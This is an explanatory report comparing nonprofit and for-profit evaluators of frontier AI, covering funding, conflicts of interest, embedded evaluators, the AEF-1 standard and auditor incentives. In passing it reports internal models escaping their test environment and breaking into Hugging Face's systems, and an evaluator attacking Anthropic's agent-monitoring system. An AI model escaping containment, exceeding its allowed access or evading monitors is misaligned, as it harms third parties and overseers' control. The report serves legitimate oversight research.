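# Nonprofit and for-profit evaluators of AI: independence, incentives and where to work

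## Who evaluates AI from outside, and how they can be influenced

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside an AI company that test its advanced models or examine how it handles the models' risks. They study frontier developers, the few firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable systems. A developer usually lets the evaluator use a nearly finished model before release. The evaluator tests, for example, whether the model can break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon, and reports the results to the developer. The developer then cites them in the model's system card, the safety document released with the model. Some evaluators also publish their own reports.

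Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (2025) that a company has a conflict of interest when it assesses its own models, which is the obvious reason to bring in outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, gives a gentler account, describing third-party assessments as a way to confirm a developer's claims, add an independent method and supplement the developer's expertise.

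People use "evaluation", "audit" and "assurance" loosely. An evaluation measures something about a model. An audit uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. Assurance is the broadest term, and Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* defines it as independently measuring and communicating how trustworthy AI systems are. Assurance firms sell audits, certificates or formal opinions that a client meets a standard. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessor, is one such firm. Its chief executive, Desai (2026), discussed who audits the AI auditors in *Schellman CEO*, which carries a note disclosing that Schellman sells these services.

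Most outside assessment of AI today is evaluation rather than auditing. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, once had to clarify that it had not "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, and that its early work on them was a set of informal pilots (*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* reproduces the statement). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes current practice as mainly capability tests on models, and proposes audits of the whole organisation, including its security and governance. Illinois's SB 315 moves in this direction by requiring large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the act (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

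### Three legal forms

| Form | Who controls it | Where its money comes from | Who gains if it grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | A board, with no shareholders behind it | Donations and grants, sometimes fees | No owners; leaders and staff gain pay, standing and influence |
| Public benefit corporation | Directors whom shareholders elect, and who must also weigh a stated public purpose | Investors and customers | Shareholders, including staff who hold equity |
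| Ordinary company | Directors whom shareholders elect | Investors and customers | Shareholders, including staff who hold equity |

In the United States, a nonprofit evaluator is usually a 501(c)(3) charity. It may charge for its work, and several do, but it may not pay out profits. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is more like an ordinary company than its name suggests. Under Delaware law, which governs many PBCs, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose. Anthropic is itself a PBC, so an evaluator and the company it evaluates can have the same legal form.

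As of December 2026, METR, Transluce (which builds tools for examining AI behaviour), SecureBio (which tests for biological risks) and Redwood Research are nonprofits. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, and Irregular, which tests their hacking skills, are companies with investors. Humane Intelligence has "PBC" (public benefit corporation) in its name. Apollo Research, best known for testing whether models deceive the people overseeing them, changed from a nonprofit to a company in January 2026, and many older pages don't reflect the change. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which also test frontier models, are government bodies.

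### Who pays for the evaluations developers cite

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study from the machine-learning conference ICML, is the best account so far of who pays for AI evaluations. It traces each of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves. Outside evaluators ran the other 166 or so, about two per system card, and the same few evaluators appear in different developers' cards. In some cases the developer helps to fund the evaluator.

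The researchers also found that funding was significantly more concentrated than chance alone would produce, with a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources recurring. This fits what is known about charitable funding. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as by far the biggest funder in AI safety, and most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

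The study covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it misses hidden ties. It also starts from system cards, whose contents developers choose, so it misses outside work that developers never commissioned or never cite. By comparison, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, which covers a different set of topics, drew on 248 third-party sources and 186 developer reports. Counting evaluations also gives a one-day test the same weight as a month-long investigation. Concentrated funding means that one funder's change of mind could hurt many evaluators at once, but it doesn't show that those evaluators are biased. Ten evaluators who share one disinterested funder could be more independent than ten with separate funders who each have a stake in the results.

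### Channels of influence

Accountants distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. An evaluator is independent in fact if no tie of money, work or friendship affects its judgement, and independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew of its ties would agree that none does. An evaluator can have one without the other. A researcher with old friends at a developer may write a scrupulous report that nobody trusts, while another with no visible ties may soften a paragraph to make sure of an invitation next year.

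Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats independence as ultimately a matter of perception and quotes METR's own test in support. METR's staff must imagine publishing every detail of a conflict, then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR would trust the assessment materially less. Perception alone seems too weak a definition, since the softened paragraph would pass. But readers can't see what evaluators are thinking, so any workable rule has to start from what readers can inspect, such as evaluators' ties.

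Fees are the most visible tie between evaluators and AI companies. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, lists its larger engagements on its *Support Us* page, including work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Free use of models is also worth money. METR takes no funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units in which developers meter the use of a model).

The prospect of future access to models can also influence evaluators. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews literature reporting that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe those models risk losing access or facing legal threats. This pressure applies to every evaluator of unreleased models, regardless of who funds it.

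An evaluator's donors or investors may also have stakes in AI developers. Bak-Coleman describes a circuit in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, which then set up evaluators. He anticipates the objection that some of these donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and answers that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions. He has a point even if the donors mean well, because a charity that holds shares in a developer has more to give away when the developer prospers. But donors are not close to the testing, so to suppress an awkward finding they would have to learn of it and put pressure on someone. Investors in a for-profit evaluator, some of which are AI developers themselves, can have the same conflict of interest and more direct influence, since shareholders vote and may sit on the board.

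Staff ties are the hardest influence to police. The field is small, and people move between developers, charities and evaluators. An evaluator's employee may be assessing former colleagues' work or hoping to be hired by them, and developers can offer equity that no charity can match.

### What an unwelcome finding costs

A simple model puts fees and access on the same scale. Suppose an evaluator has found something a developer would rather keep quiet. The expected cost of publishing is

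*C* = *p* × (*M* + *A*)

where *p* is the chance that the developer retaliates, *M* is the money it can withdraw, and *A* is the value of the access it can withdraw. Access has a money value because an evaluator that loses it also loses the donations and contracts that depended on it.

In a hypothetical example, a developer pays one evaluator 4 million dollars a year and gives it access worth another 1 million. If publishing carries a 10% chance that the developer retaliates by withdrawing both, it costs the evaluator an expected 500,000 dollars. A second evaluator takes no fees, but its donors give 4 million dollars a year for reports it could not write without access. At the same 10% risk, publishing costs it an expected 400,000 dollars, so refusing fees reduces the expected cost by only a fifth.

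Suppose a developer finds it easier to stop inviting an evaluator that takes no fees than to break a paid contract, so the chance of retaliation against that evaluator is 15%. Its expected cost rises to 600,000 dollars, more than that of the evaluator that takes fees. The two expected costs are equal when the chance is 12.5%.

The remedies change different terms in the model. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) has a chapter on separating who pays from who evaluates, with a common fund between them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) similarly proposes a body that would accredit evaluators and provide funding. Such a fund sets *M* to zero. In the example, this lowers the fee-taker's cost from 500,000 to 100,000 dollars but doesn't change the cost to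 the evaluator that never took fees. A binding right of access lowers *p* instead. If it cut the chance of retaliation to 2%, the evaluator without fees would face a cost of 80,000 dollars.

The formula leaves out a lot. Publishing brings benefits, above all a reputation for frankness, and a developer caught punishing an evaluator gets bad press. The value of *p* is hard to know, because a developer can stop inviting someone without giving a reason. Job prospects matter to the individual, not the organisation, so an employee may have much to lose from a report that does the employer little harm. Friendship can also affect an evaluator's judgement before there is any finding to publish, when they read an ambiguous log and decide that it is probably fine.

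### The September 2026 pledges

Until this year, most third-party evaluators accessed models only through an external interface. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, usually in its offices, with access to internal models, data and staff. METR ran the first such assessment in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, but the evaluators could not query the model involved.

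According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators as an ongoing arrangement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed by committing to employee-like access for independent evaluators, and the company announced its first pilots in November. The chief executives of xAI and Microsoft, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella, expressed general support but made no commitment.

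Access to a developer's offices and staff is worth more than access to an interface. Under the model, an embedded evaluator therefore has more to lose by offending the developer, unless something also makes retaliation less likely. Much of the open letter that followed on September 18, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), deals with this problem. The Forum is a network of third-party evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs. More than 100 people had signed the letter at publication, and over 200 have now signed, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

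The signatories set five minimum conditions. Frontier developers must not own or govern an embedded evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings, and the evaluator must keep full editorial control. Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms, and able to speak freely to the developer's board. They need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues even if their report is unflattering. Their access should match that of senior employees who do similar work.

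No item on the list depends on legal form, and the signatories, who signed in a personal capacity, come from charities, PBCs and ordinary companies. The list doesn't rule out fees. It also leaves developers some control over what the public reads, since they may still ask for redactions to protect intellectual property, security and a few other interests, and this exception can be broad. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

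### AEF-1 and its gaps

The letter points to AEF-1, a more detailed standard that the Forum published on December 4, 2025. It runs to about 19 pages and includes a checklist that evaluators complete for each assessment. SecureBio, which co-wrote the standard, explains point by point how it complies. An evaluator must obtain enough access, and say so if it did not. It must minimise and disclose conflicts of interest, choose its own methods, control its own analysis, and describe both so that readers can interpret the results. It may withhold dangerous or proprietary details, but a developer may not remove a result because it is unfavourable. This standard, too, is compatible with charging fees. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, takes nothing from others, and discloses which companies pay.

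People involved in the Forum answered Bak-Coleman's first post by pointing him to AEF-1, which did not reassure him. On December 3, he went through AEF-1's wording clause by clause in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026).

Bak-Coleman's complaint about employment holds up. The question in Section 2.4(5) is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* counts interests from the previous 48 months. In one case Bak-Coleman cites, a METR contributor to a report covering OpenAI had recently left OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention it. In another, a METR evaluator was in talks about a job at Anthropic during the assessment of Anthropic, and the checklist again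 recorded a "No". But Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own list of disclosures, so METR told readers more than the question required. Section 2.4 also contains a general duty to disclose potential conflicts "relevant to the evaluation", which could well cover a recent job, but the evaluator decides what is relevant.

Bak-Coleman is also right about competitors. Section 2.2 of AEF-1 requires only that "the system provider" did not control the evaluator, so it does not rule out control by the provider's rivals. For example, OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, section 2.4(3) would require Goodfire to disclose it, but section 2.2 would not bar Goodfire from evaluating OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any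 control over Goodfire. A stake like this would tempt an evaluator to be too harsh on OpenAI, whereas the usual worry is that evaluators will be too lenient. The September letter is stricter than AEF-1 here because it bars ownership or governance by any frontier developer, though a minority stake without a board seat would probably be allowed under both.

The last gap concerns donors. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. His example is a father who invests in a developer while his charity funds the evaluator. He argues that no specific question in the checklist would catch this. The general duty of disclosure might, if the evaluator knew of the holding and thought it relevant. A direct question about funders' holdings would be easy to add but harder to answer, because a nonprofit evaluator would have to ask its donors to disclose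 their investments, and some would presumably rather give elsewhere.

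## The case for nonprofit evaluators, and the doubts about it

One argument for nonprofit evaluators is that they have no shareholders who could profit from pleasing a developer. If they also refuse developers' fees, they can't lose a customer over a harsh finding. Donors often fund a programme of work rather than a single test, which leaves staff free to study questions that no developer would commission and to publish the results even when developers dislike them.

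METR comes closest to this ideal. Its first large grant, about 17 million dollars, came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Its listed supporters now also include Schmidt Sciences, The Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, several pooled funds, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, and none comes from AI companies, at least in cash.

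Because METR is free to choose its own questions, it could run a study that a company selling coding assistants would have had little reason to pay for. The randomised trial, mentioned in METR's *Why donate?*, found that experienced open-source programmers systematically overestimated how much AI tools helped their productivity.

The case for nonprofits is stronger because the science of evaluation is immature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" developers is premature. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could easily check, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. If Cotra is right, much of an evaluator's job is still to invent methods, and donors are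 more likely than clients to pay for that.

### Employee donations and free tokens

METR has tightened its rules on donations. In an earlier fundraising post, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, was open to gifts from individual employees of AI developers. The conditions included that the donors were not senior decision-makers and that such gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. This limit was high enough that METR could, in principle, have drawn 49% of its budget from people whose pay and shares depended on the companies it was testing. METR's current donations page, from May 2026 or later, rules out any gift made by a frontier developer's employees or at their direction.

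Free tokens are harder to defend. METR uses them for engineering as well as for evaluations and research, and Barnes acknowledged in the post that several developers gave it continuing free access even when it wasn't evaluating anything for them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the newsletter writer Gyges points out that tokens are these companies' main product. Gyges doesn't suspect METR of reselling them, but thinks an organisation that refuses cash and accepts tokens worth millions of dollars isn't financially independent.

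This objection goes a little far. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, and if METR paid full price for every test, its donors' money would go to the developers. The objection is much stronger for the tokens METR uses in everyday engineering. METR could buy those like any other customer, and a developer would then have one less thing it could withdraw.

The rest of METR's conflict policy relies mainly on disclosure. METR tries to remove conflicts where it can and discloses the others in its reports. To decide which ties matter, staff ask how a reasonable outsider would see them. But they have to guess the outsider's view, and people who have worked in a small field for years may find a friendship with someone at Anthropic unremarkable and misjudge how it looks to others. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, so that at least an actual outsider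 would judge them.

### Charities that charge developers

Charitable status does not require an evaluator to refuse fees. Epoch AI, for example, has worked for several of the companies whose models it measures. Its *Funders* page lists three projects for OpenAI, all related to FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch developed with OpenAI's backing. The page also lists model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI, and a small pilot for Anthropic.

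Epoch tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, so that it doesn't subsidise its partners. It puts any profit into its mission, mainly its public research. Before accepting a project, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable, though this is one of several considerations rather than a rule.

Epoch's published figures don't show that fees have made it dependent on developers, but it gives no amounts for its work for them, so readers can't compare that income with its donations. Epoch does depend heavily on one donor. Coefficient Giving accounts for about $48 million of the $50 million in donations for which Epoch gives an amount. Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio, because it expects gains to give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a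 sensible hedge, but it means that an evaluator with no owners can still have a financial interest in the industry's success.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI also charges. Its page *We are committed to transparency* says its policy is to charge for-profit developers market rates where practical and to give discounts to nonprofits and public bodies. Apollo Research took a similar view shortly before it became a company, arguing in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be "fairly compensated for their work".

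These organisations have a fair point against METR's approach. When METR tests a model without charge, its donors pay for something that a very rich company could easily afford, using money that could have funded research no company would buy. The donors may reasonably think that independence is worth this cost, which rises with every evaluation.

Transluce said in a fundraising appeal that developers had used its systems to align frontier models such as Claude 4. It may later have to judge a model that its own tools helped to shape. Accountants call this a self-review threat, and it would exist even if the developer had not paid for the tools.

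### Access on the developer's terms

An evaluator that refuses fees can still lose its access, which in the cost model can matter as much as a contract. METR was unusually frank about the consequences in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

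A company could withdraw silently until it had approved the release of any of its information. It could apparently have read its private report, disliked it and left without the public learning that it had taken part. Readers who see four companies named therefore can't tell whether another one withdrew.

METR also said that its need for strong working relationships had affected the design of the exercise and some smaller judgement calls. It was fairly reluctant to contest redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Any careful researcher would drop a weak claim, but a wish to be invited back could influence whether a researcher judges a claim relevant enough to keep, and the researcher might not notice.

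In METR's defence, the exercise gave it more freedom than earlier agreements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval. These four companies had no right to approve the public report. METR stands by its conclusions, and critics know about the silent exits and the judgement calls because METR disclosed them. Some companies might have refused to join without the option to leave quietly, and METR could not compel them.

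Gyges also complains about this lack of power. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that a bank can't opt out of supervision, while Anthropic can remove METR. That is correct, but it would also be true if METR were a company, because only a law or a binding contract could stop Anthropic from removing it.

METR's terms have also varied by project since the spring. Anthropic could veto publication of a review that METR released in October. For METR's November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether any findings depended on the redacted material. METR drafted the summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic could edit it before METR approved the final version (METR, 2026).

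METR was the same charity throughout, dealt with the same developer and took no fee, so its freedom to publish evidently depended on the terms of each agreement. A nonprofit may find it easier to refuse a bad agreement because it loses no revenue, but it loses the chance to see the model.

### What METR wrote about Anthropic

Published reviews give some idea of how much these pressures matter. The October review is the best test, because Anthropic could have blocked it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing goals their developer did not intend.

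The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

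Anthropic redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but Jurkovic and colleagues say their conclusions did not change. The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, so it was not an investigation of the company. Even so, the reviewers do not seem to have been afraid to criticise Anthropic.

In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) had already found that Anthropic did not adequately support its argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. Five months later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access, which suggests that Anthropic was not trying to punish METR for the May review.

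A sceptic might still have doubts. In October, METR accepted the conclusion Anthropic most needed, that the risk was low, but criticised the reasoning behind it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) similarly agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but said they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The risk may really have been low both times, but it may also be that criticism of a company's methods is easier to publish, and easier for the company to accept, than a finding that its models are too dangerous to use.

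These reviews can't show which explanation is right. They also cover only one developer, which presents itself as unusually careful and so has more to lose than most from blocking a critic. If a developer does use a veto, the public may never learn that there was a review.

### Donors, colleagues and friends

Gyges objects mainly to the personal closeness between evaluators and AI developers. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. Gyges praises METR's candour but thinks that, under the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic.

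Bak-Coleman finds similar overlaps across the AI Evaluator Forum's members, with the same people recurring on boards and among advisers. One METR board member is its former chief operating officer and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine oil companies in place of the AI developers, with charities called something like "Carboniferous Giving" funding the inspectors, and doubts that putting a charity between the companies and the inspectors would reassure anyone.

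These ties have also become a political problem. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. Critics had also singled out people at METR for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors fund much of AI safety. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, one complaint was that someone with a close personal tie to one of the lead outside investigators had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

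METR replied that the appointment came after the investigation had ended, and that METR takes no funding from frontier developers. The first answer covers only whether the tie to the board existed during the investigation. But METR's own test depends on a reasonable outsider's trust, and such an outsider might also want to know when the appointment first became a possibility. The second answer doesn't address personal ties.

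AI companies and safety officials defended these ties more generally, telling Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to judge what models can do. This is true and explains why the ties exist, but it doesn't make them harmless. Evaluators can still keep people off assessments of their friends' work, although a small evaluator will sometimes have nobody else to assign. For-profit evaluators recruit from the same community, so changing METR's legal form would not solve this problem.

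The complaint about donors is more specific to nonprofits. Gyges traces 10 million dollars of METR's recent funding to a programme funded by Coefficient Giving at RAND, a policy research institute. Coefficient Giving's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works there. Several prominent METR employees once held senior roles at Coefficient Giving. Gyges suspects everyone expected the RAND money to reach METR, but admits having no proof and grants that METR has mostly cut its direct tie to Coefficient Giving.

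Donors this far from the testing are unlikely to change a finding. They are more likely to influence which evaluators exist. They tend to fund people who share their view of which risks matter, and those people tend to hire others who agree with them.

But this influence needn't favour the developers. Funders who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe will probably pick evaluators who take that possibility seriously. Although their investments give them a reason to want Anthropic to prosper, they also have a reason to want its failings exposed. Bak-Coleman's comparison with oil leaves this out, since oil investors don't generally believe that oil might end humanity. A different worry remains, that evaluators with similar donors may all neglect the same risks.

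### Thirty-five people

The last objection is that METR is too small to check Anthropic's work. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, citing what METR has told the press, and thinks that only a tiny fraction of them work directly on evaluating models. Anthropic employs thousands of people, so Gyges argues that METR couldn't even record what Anthropic is doing, let alone check it.

The total seems about right. METR's staff page names 25 technical and 7 operations staff, not counting its leaders and policy team. "A tiny fraction" is probably too harsh, given how many of those people are technical, though some of the technical staff do other research. An outside evaluator also doesn't need to match a company's headcount to be useful, since it can examine a sample. One METR researcher found new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in only three weeks in March. But sampling leaves most of the company's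 work unexamined, so finding a problem this way is much easier than showing that there are none.

Money is no longer the main obstacle to growth. METR's *Funding update* (2026) announced in August that it had raised commitments of around 71 million dollars in six months, more than four times what it received through the Audacious Project. That is about 2 million dollars for each current employee, or nearly 680,000 dollars a year if spread over three years, so METR could afford to grow considerably. It has already started, and its *Progress Report* (2026) describes hiring researchers from leading doctoral programmes and an experienced chief operating officer between March and June.

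The sum also suggests that donors can evidently pay for serious oversight, a common doubt about charities, at least while they are as worried as they were in 2026. But they can't guarantee that the money will continue, and an evaluator that hires a hundred people because of one good year may have to please its donors in the next.

Small size has practical drawbacks in the meantime. An evaluator with employee-like access holds secrets that a developer's rivals and some governments would like to have. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later systematically probed its infrastructure. It believes they reached no sensitive information. A developer can cite risks like these as a good reason to limit what it shares, and METR will need to spend some of its new money on security before it can ask to see much more.

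## The case for for-profit evaluators, and the doubts about it

People who favour for-profit evaluators argue that the field needs many more staff and that companies can hire them faster than charities can. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that probably only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, most of them at a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. A charity can add staff only when donors fund them, whereas a company can hire as it gains customers. Investors will pay for staff and software even earlier because they expect a share of the profits.

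For-profit companies can raise large sums. Goodfire raised $50 million less than a year after its founding, according to its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. The company's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* reports a later round of $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The two rounds total nearly three times what METR raised in its best six months, although much of Goodfire's money goes into research and a commercial platform rather than assessments.

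Paying customers could also make an evaluator more independent, if it has enough of them. Accountants commonly see a threat to independence when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. If five frontier developers each pay an evaluator 2 million dollars a year and it has no other income, each supplies 20%. To bring each developer's share down to 10%, the evaluator would need another 10 million dollars a year from elsewhere. Banks, hospitals and software companies that use AI could supply it, and they have good reason to want to know a model's faults. The evaluator would then survive losing one developer's 2 million dollars.

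### Apollo's conversion

Apollo Research became a for-profit public benefit corporation (PBC) on January 20, 2026. Until then it had worked under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends its legal status to a smaller project. Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. It also thought that safety research and tools were far behind what AI systems needed. It expected frontier AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help build it.

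Donors had paid for much of what the new company wanted to take over. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had recommended a grant of about $1.5 million to start Apollo, and its *Apollo Research General Support* records a later one of about $2.2 million. An American charity can't give its assets to a company's owners, so Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property, and the new company bought it from the nonprofit at that price. The nonprofit is to spend its remaining money on its mission, for example by helping to build the field of evaluations. Apollo says it had told foundations that it might convert, and had discussed the possibility publicly since 2023.

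This seems a careful approach. But Apollo hired the valuer itself, and its announcement doesn't include the valuer's name or the price, so outsiders can't judge whether the charity got a fair deal.

The venture firm 50Y led Apollo's first investment round, and none of the ten investors Apollo names is a frontier developer. Their money is for a product team, separate from the research staff, whose first tools monitor and control AI coding agents. Philanthropy still pays for part of Apollo's governance work and some of its research. Apollo evidently doesn't expect customers to pay for all the work it thinks is worth doing, which is the main argument for nonprofits.

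To protect its mission from commercial pressure, Apollo reserves board seats for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and have a mandate to put the mission ahead of other considerations. One of the board's three seats is for a mission director. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, was the first to take it. If the board grows to six, a second mission director will join.

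A mission director can hear of a bad plan early, argue against it and resign if that fails. On a board of three, Kokotajlo needs only one ally for a majority, but the other two directors can outvote Kokotajlo. Two mission directors on a board of six would have only a third of the votes. With one ally they could force a tie, which normally blocks a proposal, but they couldn't pass a proposal of their own.

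Apollo didn't mention a veto in its announcement or explain who appoints or removes mission directors. If ordinary shareholders can replace them, the seats will protect the mission only as long as shareholders want them to. Apollo said it was still working on other safeguards. Even a veto would apply only to decisions that come before the board, such as a sale of the company. Boards don't vote on whether to call a test result "concerning" or merely "notable" in a report, and commercial pressure could easily affect that choice.

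### Assurance firms and the demand from law

Law will create some of the market that Apollo expects. The annual audits under Illinois's SB 315 begin in 2028. In Europe, developers that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must already arrange independent external evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that signs is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. The exception for when qualified evaluators can't be found helps the case for for-profit evaluators, because a shortage gives developers a legitimate reason to go without one.

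Assurance firms could help to meet this demand. Their established products for AI developers cover ordinary computer security. Some firms carry out penetration tests, in which hired hackers attack a client's systems. Others issue SOC 2 reports on how a company protects its customers' data, or certify that it meets ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes these services as mature, and some leading developers buy them. But a SOC 2 report does not assess whether a model deceives the people overseeing it, and checks on risks specific to AI are much less developed. These include checks on how well a developer protects its model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned.

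The large accounting firms have staff, standard procedures and long experience with conflict-of-interest rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that they could lead audits and subcontract the technical work to specialists, while remaining responsible for the whole audit. A specialist such as METR or Apollo might then do most of the difficult work under an accounting firm's name. To discourage firms from merely lending their names, the paper suggests requiring lead auditors to sign their findings.

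A developer that buys an evaluation voluntarily presumably wants to learn from it or to impress someone, while one that buys it because the law requires it may just want to pass cheaply.

### When the client pays

In the client-pays model, a company chooses and pays its own auditor. This can reward leniency even if nobody lies. Suppose two auditors are equally honest, but one tends to read ambiguous evidence more generously. Clients will hire that auditor more often, and the stricter one will struggle. Reputation discourages leniency, because a report that nobody believes is of little use to the client. But this only works if readers can recognise a lenient report, and outsiders usually can't without seeing the underlying evidence.

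The strongest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories must have an environmental audit every year. Normally the factory hires the auditor, who measures its pollution and reports to the regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half kept the normal system. For the rest, the researchers chose the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, more accurate auditors also earned more.

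Under the normal system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. The new system cut such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The factories also polluted less, and the dirtiest reduced their pollution the most.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. They were all private businesses, so for-profit auditors could become much more honest without changing their legal form. Gujarat already had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit a factory for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Those rules evidently achieved little while factories chose the auditors and almost nobody checked the readings.

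It's unclear which part of the new system worked. The researchers introduced the parts together, so the experiment could not separate their effects, although other evidence suggested that the accuracy bonus helped. They thought the parts depended on one another. Without repeat readings, for example, a factory could still have bribed an auditor it had not chosen. So a central fund for AI evaluators might do much less on its own.

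Repeat readings are also harder to arrange for AI. A second evaluator can rerun a test of a model's hacking skills, much as a technician can measure the same chimney again, but nobody can remeasure the chance that a model will one day turn against its developer. This kind of judgement matters most in reviews such as METR's. The size of the effect may not carry over to AI either. Factories in the normal system paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it would usually have cost to take all the measurements, so some auditors probably never took them. AI evaluators put their names to published reports, and other researchers would be keen to expose any faults. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries.

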